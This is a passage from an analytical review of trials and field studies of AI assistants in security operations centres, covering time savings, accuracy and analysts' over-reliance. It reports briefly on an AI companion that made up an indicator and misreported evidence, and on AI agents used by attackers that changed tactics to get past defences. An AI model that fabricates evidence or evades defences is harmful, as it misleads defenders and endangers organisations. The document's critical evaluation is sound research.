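Here A₀ and A₁ are the adopters' average times before and after adoption, and C₀ and C₁ are the control group's averages for the same periods. Suppose the adopters' average falls from 100 minutes to 65 while the control group's falls from 90 to 85. The adopters saved 35 minutes, but the control group's change suggests they would have saved 5 of those without adopting, so the estimated effect is a saving of 30 minutes.

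Comparing how much each group changed removes any constant difference between them, such as one having more experienced staff throughout. The comparison assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. An organisation that buys Copilot might also hire analysts or tidy up its alert rules in the same quarter, and the benefit would be wrongly attributed to Copilot. For this reason, Bono and colleagues describe the result as an association and do not claim that Copilot caused it.

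The study found no significant effect in the first two months after adoption. In the third month, mean time to resolution was 30.13% lower, with a p-value of 0.0487. If Copilot had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance slightly less than 5% of the time.

This result is only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested three months. If Copilot had no effect and the three tests were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result. The range of plausible effects is wide, from almost nothing to a reduction of more than half. Analysts may need two months to learn a new tool, which would explain the delay. Bono and colleagues report that the result held up under several other models of the data. Similar reductions in a fourth and fifth month would be much stronger evidence.

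The study excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours. Some of those were probably cases that an analyst had left open overnight, which would distort an average. But the cutoff also removes long, difficult investigations and can bias the comparison. If Copilot shortened a case from 14 hours to 10, the case would enter the sample and raise the adopters' average. If Copilot led an analyst to spend 13 hours on a case that would otherwise have taken 10, the case would drop out and the average would fall.

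Time to resolution also doesn't show whether the analyst reached the right conclusion. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) used a more direct measure of this, how often analysts had to reopen an incident. Reopenings fell by 68% among Copilot users. Without the researchers' filtering of the data, the fall was 19% and not statistically significant. Microsoft's e-book reports only the 68% figure.

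An incident may also stay closed because nobody noticed the mistake, so reopenings are an incomplete measure of errors.

### The phishing triage agent

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a newer product, an agent that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious. The agent closes those it classifies as harmless, so analysts read only those it classifies as malicious.

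Bono randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 real emails to classify:

- 52 analysts worked without the agent.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had judged malicious first.
- 59 had the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

Analysts could earn up to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy.

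Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure from a trial in which analysts with the agent went through all 25 emails, including those it had judged harmless. The calculation used their times and answers to estimate what would have happened if they had read only the emails the agent had judged malicious.

Bono attributes 83% of the gain to that filtering and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The emails came from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious, and the agent had judged all 93 correctly. An analyst who trusted it would read 11 emails instead of 93.

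The gain is smaller if more of the emails are malicious or the agent makes mistakes:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at close to 80% on large samples, so the second and fourth rows are probably more realistic than the first.

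The reported 77% gain in verdict accuracy is a rise in F1 from 0.53 to 0.93, and it also assumes a perfect agent. Analysts working alone flagged many harmless emails, so their precision was only 42%. With a perfect agent filtering the emails, they would never see a harmless one, so their precision would be 100% however they worked.

With an agent at 80%, F1 was 0.77, 48% higher than for analysts working alone. But analysts caught 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% without the agent. Bono treats this as no loss of protection because the difference is not statistically significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a real one. The lower figure follows from the design, since the agent passes on 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, which leaves about 70%. If those averages held, 30 of every 100 malicious emails would get through, compared with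 21 without the agent.

To test whether analysts accepted the agent's verdicts without question, Bono had to plant mistakes, because the agent had made none on these emails. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict, both with plausible reasons. The table shows how often analysts gave the same verdict as the agent. Analysts working without the agent never saw its verdicts, so their column shows how often they reached the same answer on their own.

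| Agent's verdict | Same verdict from analysts with the agent | Same verdict from analysts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, and right | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, but wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Analysts with the agent spent 53% longer on malicious emails than analysts without it. Bono concludes that they did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious, and the figures support that.

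The analysts were much readier to accept a "not malicious" verdict. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while analysts working without the agent missed 17% of the same kind. This over-reliance affected the more dangerous type of mistake. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the figures come from about 26 misses among 56 people and 9 among 52, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

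Bono argues that analysts gain little from reviewing emails that the agent has cleared, since they usually agree with it. Closing those emails automatically saves time, but analysts then miss every malicious email the agent wrongly clears. In the trial, they caught a little over half of these.

Microsoft reports similar gains for another agent, which helps administrators set the rules for who can log in. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports that accuracy rose by 48% and time taken fell by 43%. Setting these rules helps prevent break-ins but is not part of investigating them.

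### A trial outside Microsoft

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry non-profit, ran a randomised trial of an assistant from Dropzone AI. Its 148 participants worked in security operations or incident response. Each investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Participants with the assistant finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

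Dropzone AI, whose product the trial tested, is a member of the Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance states that the company had no influence on the content. The trial is therefore independent of Microsoft but not entirely independent of Dropzone AI.

The published accuracy figures for unassisted analysts conflict. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of assisted analysts and 68% of unassisted analysts reached the right conclusion on the first alert, and 85% and 63% did on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same figures for assisted analysts but 86% and 81% for unassisted analysts. The Alliance's headline claim of 22% to 29% greater accuracy matches the percentage-point differences in its own figures. With Virtualization Review's figures, the gains would be only 11 and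 4 points.

Analysts with and without the assistant rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the assistant did not make people overconfident. But if the Alliance's figures are right, about a third of the unassisted analysts were wrong while the assisted group was nearly always right, so their confidence ratings would not have shown which group needed help.

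The Alliance also reports that the assistant reduced fatigue. Unassisted analysts covered 29% fewer of the expected steps in their second investigation than in their first, and assisted analysts covered 16% fewer. The two investigations involved different alerts, so part of the drop may have come from the second alert being harder to investigate fully.

### Resolving an incident and containing an intruder

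Security teams often shorten these measures to "MTTR", which can stand for mean time to resolve, respond or recover. Each covers a different part of an incident, and none necessarily shows when the intruder lost access.

Suppose an attack goes like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | An intruder logs in with a stolen password |
| 09:10 | The system raises an alert |
| 09:50 | An analyst opens the incident |
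| 10:20 | The analyst disables the account and isolates the computer |
| 11:30 | The analyst finishes the report and marks the incident resolved |

The time to resolution is 100 minutes, from 09:50 to 11:30. The intruder has access for 80 minutes, from 09:00 to 10:20. If an assistant saves 30 minutes on the report, the time to resolution falls by 30%, but the intruder still has access for 80 minutes.

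If the assistant clears false alarms and the analyst opens this incident 30 minutes sooner, the intruder loses access 30 minutes earlier. The time to resolution stays at 100 minutes, though, because it doesn't include the wait before the analyst opens the incident.

Microsoft's 2025 follow-up measured how long analysts took to classify data-loss alerts, which warn that sensitive information may be leaving the organisation. Timing started when the system raised the alert, so it included any wait before an analyst began work. Microsoft's e-book reports an 18% reduction in this time, though classifying an alert does not itself stop a leak.

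Waiting time matters because intruders move quickly. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* cites a 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike, in which criminals took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In the example, an intruder moving at the average speed would have reached a second computer before the analyst opened the incident.

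The security company Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days after first gaining access, according to Binary Defense's *The Metric to Anchor Your Agentic SOC Evaluation On*. An assistant that an analyst consults after opening an incident can't shorten that time.

Microsoft's e-book describes the 30% reduction in time to resolution as "enabling faster threat containment", but Bono and colleagues did not measure containment in that study. Neither did Edelman and colleagues or the Cloud Security Alliance.

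The nearest evidence on Security Copilot comes from the 2025 follow-up, in which its users had 23% fewer alerts per incident. Analysts may be stopping attacks earlier, before they set off more alerts, as Microsoft's e-book suggests. The number would also fall if analysts closed an incident too early and later alerts went into a new one, or if the adopters happened to face simpler attacks.

IBM's annual survey of data breaches measures how long organisations take to contain breaches but doesn't test any particular assistant. In the 2026 edition, organisations took an average of 247 days, 183 to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that organisations using AI and automation extensively in security were about 65 days faster than those that used neither.

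Organisations that can afford extensive automation probably also have more staff and better records, so the survey doesn't show that AI accounts for the 65 days. Changes in the overall average are also hard to interpret. IBM credited AI-powered defences with bringing the average down to 241 days, its lowest in nine years, in its *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, but the average was six days higher a year later.

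Canale measured time to contain directly, though only in the simulated company. The median was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed each case first and 8.9 minutes when the system acted automatically. Automatic containment stopped fewer attacks and included some wrongful actions. The realism of the 28.7-minute figure depends on how well the simulation modeled human review, because no working analysts took part.

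## Assistants in working security operations centres

The Security Copilot trials timed people on set tasks. Analysts in a working SOC decide for themselves when to ask an assistant something, what to ask and how much of the answer to use, and few studies have observed them doing so. In their survey of AI for screening alerts, Ndichu and colleagues rated only a small subset of 87 core studies as evidence from real operations. The rest used public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

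### What analysts asked GPT-4

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, and volunteered to try the model. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's security systems, and the company barred analysts from entering confidential data.

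The researchers sorted the queries by task:

| Task | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing or editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Code, scripts and text-matching patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Understanding tools and software | 163 | 5% |
| Greetings, thanks and questions about the model | 156 | 5% |
| Files and malware | 153 | 5% |
| Attacks and threat intelligence | 141 | 5% |
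| Writing log searches and processing data | 120 | 4% |
| Defining concepts | 30 | 1% |
| Everything else | 362 | 12% |

When analysts had a question about a command, they typically pasted it in and asked what it did. Most exchanges were short, and 41% of interactions consisted of a single query. Use was very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 queries while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users.

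Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but GPT-4 had no access to the logs and analysts couldn't paste in confidential ones, so it often lacked the information needed for a verdict. Analysts might ask for more verdicts from an assistant that can read the logs.

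### How much of this resembles looking something up in ATT&CK

The closest matches are the 141 queries about attacks and the 30 about concepts, which together make up 5.5% of the total. The researchers also recorded each query's subject separately from its task. For 13 queries, the subject was MITRE-related questions and answers, which the researchers grouped with training and interview preparation. If none of the 13 are among the 171 already counted, the share rises to 6.0%. Even that is probably too high, because the attack category includes software vulnerabilities, which ATT&CK does not catalogue.

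The command queries are closer to technique mapping. An analyst who asks what a command does first needs an explanation of it, and can then use ATT&CK to learn why an attacker might run it and which groups have done so. Adding the queries about commands, files and malware brings the share to about 42%. But the researchers labelled only 25 of the 948 command queries as threat analysis, so for most of them ATT&CK would have provided background to the answer.

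These figures come from one company and one model. Analysts could also look up ATT&CK entries on MITRE's website, and those lookups would not appear in the query records.

### A companion built inside a university SOC

The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (September 2026) does have access to the logs. Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida worked as junior analysts in a university's SOC during a 14-month study. They found that analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one system into another, and built an AI companion to do that part:

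1. The analyst enters a ticket number, and the companion retrieves the alert.
2. It checks any outside address or domain against services that record malicious ones.
3. It searches the central logs for the internal computer that contacted that address.
4. It uses network records to identify the computer and its owner.
5. It drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and the evidence.

The companion can read data in these systems but can't change it. It runs on a model inside the SOC, so the names of staff and students stay there. Its listed sources do not include ATT&CK, although it can search the web. For these tickets, the analysts mainly needed to know whose computer was involved and what it had contacted.

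The researchers first used the companion on their own tickets, then offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months. They examined 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets.

### How analysts reshaped it

Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. They normally attached a screenshot of every lookup to their reports, but the companion gave the results as text. One analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, even though the text was correct.

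On 28 May 2026, the researchers changed the companion so that it took a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The model handles only text, so it can't make up such an image. Analysts' use of the companion rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Other changes during those months, including a new default report layout in July, probably also contributed.

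Analysts could also rewrite the companion's standing instructions to set the order of its checks and the layout of its reports. The researchers measured how closely each final report matched the companion's draft. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50% on this measure, because it contains the same addresses and computer names.

| Instructions used | Tickets | Median match with the draft |
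|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Researchers' revised default | 15 | 94.2% |
| Analyst's own | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that analysts trust the companion more when they have customised it themselves. The figures are consistent with this, but the analysts who wrote their own instructions may already have liked the tool. The revised default changed only the layout, so some of the higher match probably came from drafts that needed less reformatting.

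*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the same researchers had already tried this approach for six months in a multinational company's SOC, with 18 participants. They built tools for tracing the cause of an incident, finding the organisation's computers and writing log searches. Analysts were sceptical at first, but later supplied examples from their own work and kept using the tools. The developers worked alongside the analysts in both SOCs, so analysts might respond differently to a product bought from a vendor.

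### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts reused the companion's text in 98 of the 108 reports, 35 of them word for word. They kept its recommendation in 74 and agreed with its verdict in 72. The published counts are enough to work out how the verdicts changed:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
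| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Many of the changes depended on local knowledge. Of the 26 alerts that went from uncertain to benign, 15 came from one rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at the university often use the service, but the companion had no source for this.

One of the seven changes from malicious to benign corrected a clear error. The alert had mentioned a malware sample only as background, but the companion reported it as being on the computer. The companion had also looked the sample up on VirusTotal, so a screenshot of the genuine page could appear to support the false claim. The researchers regard the other six changes as judgement calls.

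Analysts raised the seriousness of only two tickets and accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Most alerts are false, so most of those verdicts were probably right. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so an attack that the companion wrongly cleared could have gone unnoticed.

The companion also made up one indicator, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, so they never questioned most drafts this way.

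### Time and trust

The researchers timed each ticket from when the analyst loaded it into the companion to when the analyst closed it. They had no records of how long tickets took without the companion, so they asked the analysts to estimate.

| Analyst | Median with the companion | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar case |
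| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%. The measured times include interruptions, so the analysts' working time was probably shorter. But the analysts' estimates come from memory and may be no more reliable than the novices' estimates in Microsoft's first trial. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion. A5's median time was more than twice A5's own estimate for a routine ticket, so the evidence for a saving is weaker for that analyst.

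By the end, A2 reported never working on tickets without the companion. The researchers saw little sign of blind trust, since analysts changed verdicts and caught errors. They add that using an unofficial tool at their own risk encourages analysts to be cautious, and that this might change if managers formally approved the tool.

### What practitioners expect

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. Each suggested uses for a model in a security operations centre and rated them by impact and feasibility.

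The interviewees generally rated summarising threat intelligence and writing incident reports as both useful and feasible. One engineer's SOC was testing report drafting at the time of the interview and later put it into regular use. Most did not yet consider incident analysis feasible. A manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers at an odd hour. The model needed the backup schedule to avoid this error. ATT&CK would not have corrected it, since attackers do steal data in that way.

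Participants rated over-reliance as the greatest of the five risks presented to them. SOCs have long struggled with false alarms, but these practitioners worried more that an analyst would accept a wrong all-clear and miss an attack. One manager expected this to happen gradually, as people skipped one review because the model had been right so far, then skipped another. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

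A1, an analyst with more than 20 years' experience, disagreed with colleagues who thought automatic responses were too risky. A1 argued that acting late is more dangerous than acting on a wrong classification, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The argument is strong for an ordinary employee's account but weaker for one that runs a hospital system or a payroll, where a day's lockout could do serious harm.

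Nearly all the participants mentioned retrieval as a way to reduce errors, but only one reported using it, in an assistant that trains new staff. The ATT&CK assistants that researchers have built may therefore be uncommon in working SOCs, though 25 interviews can't establish how common they are.

These are opinions, and people who volunteer for such interviews may be unusually interested in the technology. Some of the doubts about incident analysis may also be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since early 2025, but better models alone would not have fixed the backup problem.

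### Summaries by a model alone and with an analyst

At the end of an investigation, someone has to summarise it for managers, auditors and lawyers. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, a 2025 study mostly by Google researchers, tested two ways of using a model for this.

When the model worked alone, its summaries had the omissions and errors described earlier. Writing them jointly saved analysts effort and made the summaries more readable and consistent.

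A readable summary can still be wrong, so those gains do not show that analysts removed the model's errors. The analyst is also probably the last person to check the summary against the evidence, because an auditor or lawyer may never see the logs.

### Whether people catch wrong answers

Field studies record the errors that someone noticed. Singh and colleagues, for example, found that one analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it despite apparent errors. The researchers did not score the model's answers, so they can't say how many errors went unnoticed.

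*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with people who were not security analysts. Each participant did half the cases alone and half with a language model. One group of 34 classified emails as phishing or legitimate, using Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Another group of 24, with backgrounds in computer science, classified network traffic records as normal or as intrusions, using GPT-4.

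| | Phishing emails | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 working alone | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| F1 with the model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong answers kept despite right advice | 8 | 6 |

The model helped participants more often than it misled them, but most of its advice was right. Participants abandoned three correct answers on emails and five on intrusions, and these counts should be compared with the number of times the model was wrong. About 12 of its 138 phishing responses were incorrect, as were six or seven of its intrusion responses. Participants therefore abandoned a correct answer after about a quarter of the wrong responses on emails and most of those on intrusions. These proportions are rough, because the numbers are very small and a participant could ask several questions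 about one case.

Confident wording made people more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. In the phishing task, the odds that a participant followed a definite answer were nearly five times the odds for a hedged one.

Both models are now old, and current ones would make fewer mistakes on these tasks. Users would not necessarily get better at catching the remaining mistakes, because someone who rarely sees an error has less reason to look for one.

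### Why juniors may gain most and check least

Novices gained far more accuracy than professionals in the Microsoft trials, which makes sense because the model gave them knowledge they lacked. The same gap in knowledge makes the model's errors harder for them to see. Suppose a junior analyst asks a model to explain a scrambled command they can't read, and the explanation leaves out the part that downloads a second program. The junior analyst would have to unscramble the command to notice, while a senior analyst might spot the omission at a glance.

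Some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed also argued that only experts can reliably find errors in a model's output. That conflicts with the common view that models are most useful to junior staff. Participants also named time pressure, tiredness, growing familiarity and persuasive explanations as reasons for not checking. These factors affect senior analysts as well, but juniors usually handle the first review of alerts, where the volume is greatest.

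There is little direct evidence on how the ability to catch errors varies with experience. Tariq and colleagues tested only non-experts, so we can't tell from their results whether professionals would have done better. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial were professionals, and many still accepted the planted all-clear. In the university SOC, managers gave the companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience, to reduce the chance of missed errors, so its use there provides no evidence about newer analysts.

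Using a model might help juniors learn to check. In the phishing task, participants who started with the model improved when they later worked alone. But scores also rose in the group that worked alone first, so practice could explain much of the improvement. One of the practitioners feared instead that a generation of analysts would become unable to work without models.

Another participant was pleased that juniors now ask a model their questions, which left senior staff more time for other work. This change may also remove a safeguard, because a senior colleague who answers a question can notice that the junior has misunderstood the case.

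Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts handle alerts under time pressure, with and without a model. The experiment would also vary the explanations and sources the model gives. A SOC could run a smaller version by planting a few wrong answers in a training exercise and counting how many each group catches. Ndichu and colleagues define a measure of how far analysts' accuracy falls during a shift, so the SOC could also plant errors in the first and last hours to see whether tired analysts catch fewer.

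## How accurate an answer must be

The accuracy an assistant needs varies between jobs in the same SOC, depending on how long each job takes by hand, how many of the assistant's errors the analyst catches, and how much damage the missed errors do.

### When an assistant saves time

On average, asking an assistant pays off when

M > A + (1 − p) × [c × R + (1 − c) × H]

The letters stand for:

- M, the minutes the job takes by hand
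- A, the minutes it takes to ask the assistant and check the answer
- p, the assistant's accuracy, as the share of its answers that are right
- c, the share of wrong answers that the analyst catches
- R, the minutes it takes to redo the job after catching an error
- H, the harm of a missed error, converted into minutes of work

In this invented example, a lookup takes 10 minutes by hand. Asking the assistant takes 1 minute and checking its answer takes 2, so A is 3. The analyst catches 80% of wrong answers and does those lookups by hand. Each missed error adds 480 minutes of work, or one working day, perhaps because the analyst closed a case too early and colleagues had to repair the damage.

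A wrong answer then loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 480 = 104 minutes on average. A right answer saves 7 minutes, so the assistant can be wrong at most 7/104 of the time, which means its accuracy must exceed about 93%. If a missed error loses only 30 minutes, for example on a search for a file that does not exist, a wrong answer loses 14 minutes on average and 50% accuracy is enough.

| Share of errors caught | Accuracy needed if a missed error costs 30 minutes | Accuracy needed if it costs 480 minutes |
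|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% | 97% |
| 80% | 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 36% | 79% |

The first row uses the catch rate from Bono's phishing trial, where analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. In the 480-minute column, raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% lowers the accuracy needed by 14 points. A SOC might gain that much by adding links to sources or screenshots of each lookup, without changing the model.

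The averages can hide rare but severe errors. A mean harm of 480 minutes could come from 99 missed errors that waste no time and one that wastes 100 working days. At 93% accuracy, with 80% of errors caught and 50 questions a day, the harmful miss would come about once every five months, and the SOC would see only savings until then.

### People make mistakes too

The calculation assumes that a manual lookup is always right. This assumption favors the human, because analysts in the phishing trial missed about a fifth of the malicious emails when they worked without the agent.

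Suppose 3% of manual answers are wrong without anyone noticing, and each of these errors causes 480 minutes of harm. Every manual lookup or redo then takes 10 + 0.03 × 480 = 24.4 minutes on average, including the expected harm, and the accuracy the assistant needs falls from 93% to about 81%. A SOC that demands near-perfect answers from an assistant should therefore first measure how often its analysts are right without one.

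### Several answers in a row

An investigation usually depends on more than one answer. An analyst might ask what a command does, which technique it shows, what the attacker usually does next, which log would record that, and how to search the log. If each answer has an 86% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.86⁵, or about 47%. To raise that to 90%, each answer would need about a 98% chance of being right.

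Krishna's best chatbot scored 86 on AttackQA, but that was an average mark, so it can't be used directly as the chance of a right answer.

Errors in one investigation are often not independent. If all five answers rest on the same reading of one log line, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 86%. But an early mistake can also lead the analyst to ask the later questions about the wrong computer, and then even accurate answers are useless.

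If the analyst checks each answer and corrects 80% of the errors, 2.8% of the answers remain wrong, and the chance that all five are right rises from 47% to 87%. Checking only the final conclusion would probably help less, because an error in the first step may no longer be visible by then.

### An economic model of a whole SOC

In October 2026, Pellegrino Casoria and colleagues applied a similar calculation to a whole SOC in *From Hype to ROI*. Their simulated SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 208 reach an analyst. Each of those 208 takes 10 minutes to an hour, depending on severity. From the published inputs, the total is about 69 hours of work a day, costing about $4,800.

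With an assistant, the analysts' time on each task is multiplied by

E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

E is the assistant's accuracy. η (eta) is the time a right answer takes, including the analyst's prompting and checking, as a share of the manual time. β (beta) is the time wasted on a wrong answer before the analyst redoes the task. The researchers set η at 0.75, based mainly on the Microsoft trials. They used the same value for β in their main case, where the analyst finds the error only after finishing the assisted attempt.

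When η and β are equal, the formula simplifies to η + (1 − E), which means the analyst always spends the assisted time and redoes the whole task whenever the answer is wrong. This is the same as the earlier condition when every error is caught. At η = 0.75, the assistant saves time only if its accuracy exceeds 75%. If setup costs another 10% of the labour bill, the threshold rises to 85%.

The researchers compared six options. Three were models accessed over the internet and paid for by use, and three ran on graphics processors that the SOC rents. They took each one's accuracy from security benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The table shows the costs, calculated from their average inputs, as a percentage of what the SOC pays its analysts without an assistant.

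| Model | Accuracy | Labour | Technology | Set-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by use, high accuracy | 92% | 83 | 2 | 10 | 95 |
| Paid by use, middle | 87% | 88 | 0 | 10 | 98 |
| Paid by use, low | 58% | 117 | 2 | 10 | 129 |
| Self-hosted, high accuracy | 88% | 87 | 20 | 10 | 117 |
| Self-hosted, middle | 75% | 100 | 4 | 10 | 114 |
| Self-hosted, low | 45% | 130 | 4 | 10 | 144 |

Only the first two cost less than having no assistant, and the savings are small. The researchers therefore tested how uncertainty in the inputs would affect the result. For each configuration, they drew accuracy, speed, alert volume and other inputs at random 10,000 times and counted how often the assistant made money. They repeated this at four levels of uncertainty, with standard deviations from 5% to 35% of the average.

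Most configurations lost money. Only the accurate pay-per-use models had at least an 80% chance of profit, and only with set-up costs under 10% and the lowest uncertainty. Once uncertainty reached 25%, no model had an 80% chance of profit. In almost every configuration in the main case, the worst tenth of outcomes lost more than half of the set-up spending.

The 10% limit is also harder for a small SOC to meet. Over three years, it comes to about $530,000 for the simulated SOC. An organisation with the same mix of alerts but only roughly 100 a day, the median the researchers cite, would have about $53,000 for training, integration and new procedures.

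### Why autonomy mattered more than rework

The researchers tried two improvements separately. For the most accurate models, the affordable set-up cost rose from about 10% of the labour bill to 20% when analysts recognised wrong answers immediately (β = 0), and to between 80% and 90% when right answers needed no human time (η = 0).

At 92% accuracy, right answers still take 0.92 × 0.75 = 69% of the original labour, because an analyst prompts the assistant and checks each answer. Wrong answers waste only 0.08 × 0.75 = 6%, so removing the checks saves more than ten times as much labour as spotting errors sooner. For the least accurate model, wrong answers waste 41% and right answers take 34%, so spotting errors sooner matters more.

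But if nobody reads the answers, the wrong ones go uncaught. The researchers estimate how many resulting breaches a fully automated SOC could afford, using an average US breach cost of $10.22 million. With their inputs, the best model saves about $3,800 a day after technology and set-up costs, so one extra breach every seven years would cancel the saving.

The same calculation allows far fewer extra breaches when analysts check everything, because the best model then saves only about $230 a day. One extra breach in about 120 years would cancel that saving. Analysts who check should miss fewer errors, but no SOC could confirm such a low breach rate from its own records.

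### What the model leaves out

Apart from the breach estimate, the researchers assume that analysts catch and redo every wrong answer, so the final work is as good as it would have been without the assistant. This assumption leaves out both missed errors and improvements in quality, such as novices' much higher accuracy with Copilot in Microsoft's first trial.

The researchers also leave out critical incidents and the work of containing an attack and restoring systems. They use one speed and one accuracy for all tasks, but in the Microsoft trial, professionals were 46% faster on summaries and 26% slower on response questions. A SOC might therefore profit from using an assistant only for reports, even if using it for everything loses money.

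Some of the inputs are probably too pessimistic. The 25% time saving already reflects time people lost to the assistant's mistakes, so adding rework separately may count some of those mistakes twice. The self-hosting cost is a deliberate overestimate, and many of the models behind the accuracy figures are obsolete.

Other inputs may be too optimistic. A model that answers 92% of multiple-choice questions correctly may do worse on a log line with no options to choose from. The researchers based the analysts' time per alert on their own experience and had senior practitioners review it. They have not yet tested the model on data from a working SOC.

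### How quickly intruders move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer they break into to another. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026), down from 48 minutes in 2024 and 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018, when the company began reporting it. These averages cover criminal groups that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells defences against them.

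The five lookups in the earlier example take 50 minutes by hand, about the average breakout time in 2024 and far longer than the 2025 average. With the assistant they take 15 minutes, or about 21 if it is 86% accurate and the analyst redoes the lookups where they catch an error. The analyst would finish before an average intruder spread to other systems, but would have a 13% chance of acting on at least one wrong answer.

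Some intruders move too fast for five lookups of any kind. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes one who went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. Pogorelec (2026) reports that attackers with stolen credentials take eight minutes on average to log in.

AI agents are making attacks faster still. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, reports CrowdStrike's estimate that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later it had five password hashes from the domain controller. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told a conference in September 2026 that "breakout time is over," and the company is now moving away from it as a measure.

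Urgency can lower the accuracy that an assistant needs. If every minute of delay does as much harm as four ordinary minutes, and a missed error still does as much harm as 480 ordinary minutes, the threshold falls from 93% to about 78%. But if the harm of a missed error also quadruples, the threshold returns to 93%. A SOC facing a fast intruder therefore has to weigh the damage from waiting against the damage from a wrong answer before it accepts less accurate answers. Waiting is often worse when the step is easy to undo, such as locking an employee's account.

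Faster lookups also help little if the delay lies elsewhere. In September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, and used AI agents for much of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response and needed another nine hours to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, and a better assistant would not have made that faster.

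### Published requirements

No standards body, government agency or SOC operator appears to have published a minimum accuracy for these assistants. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI defends networks.

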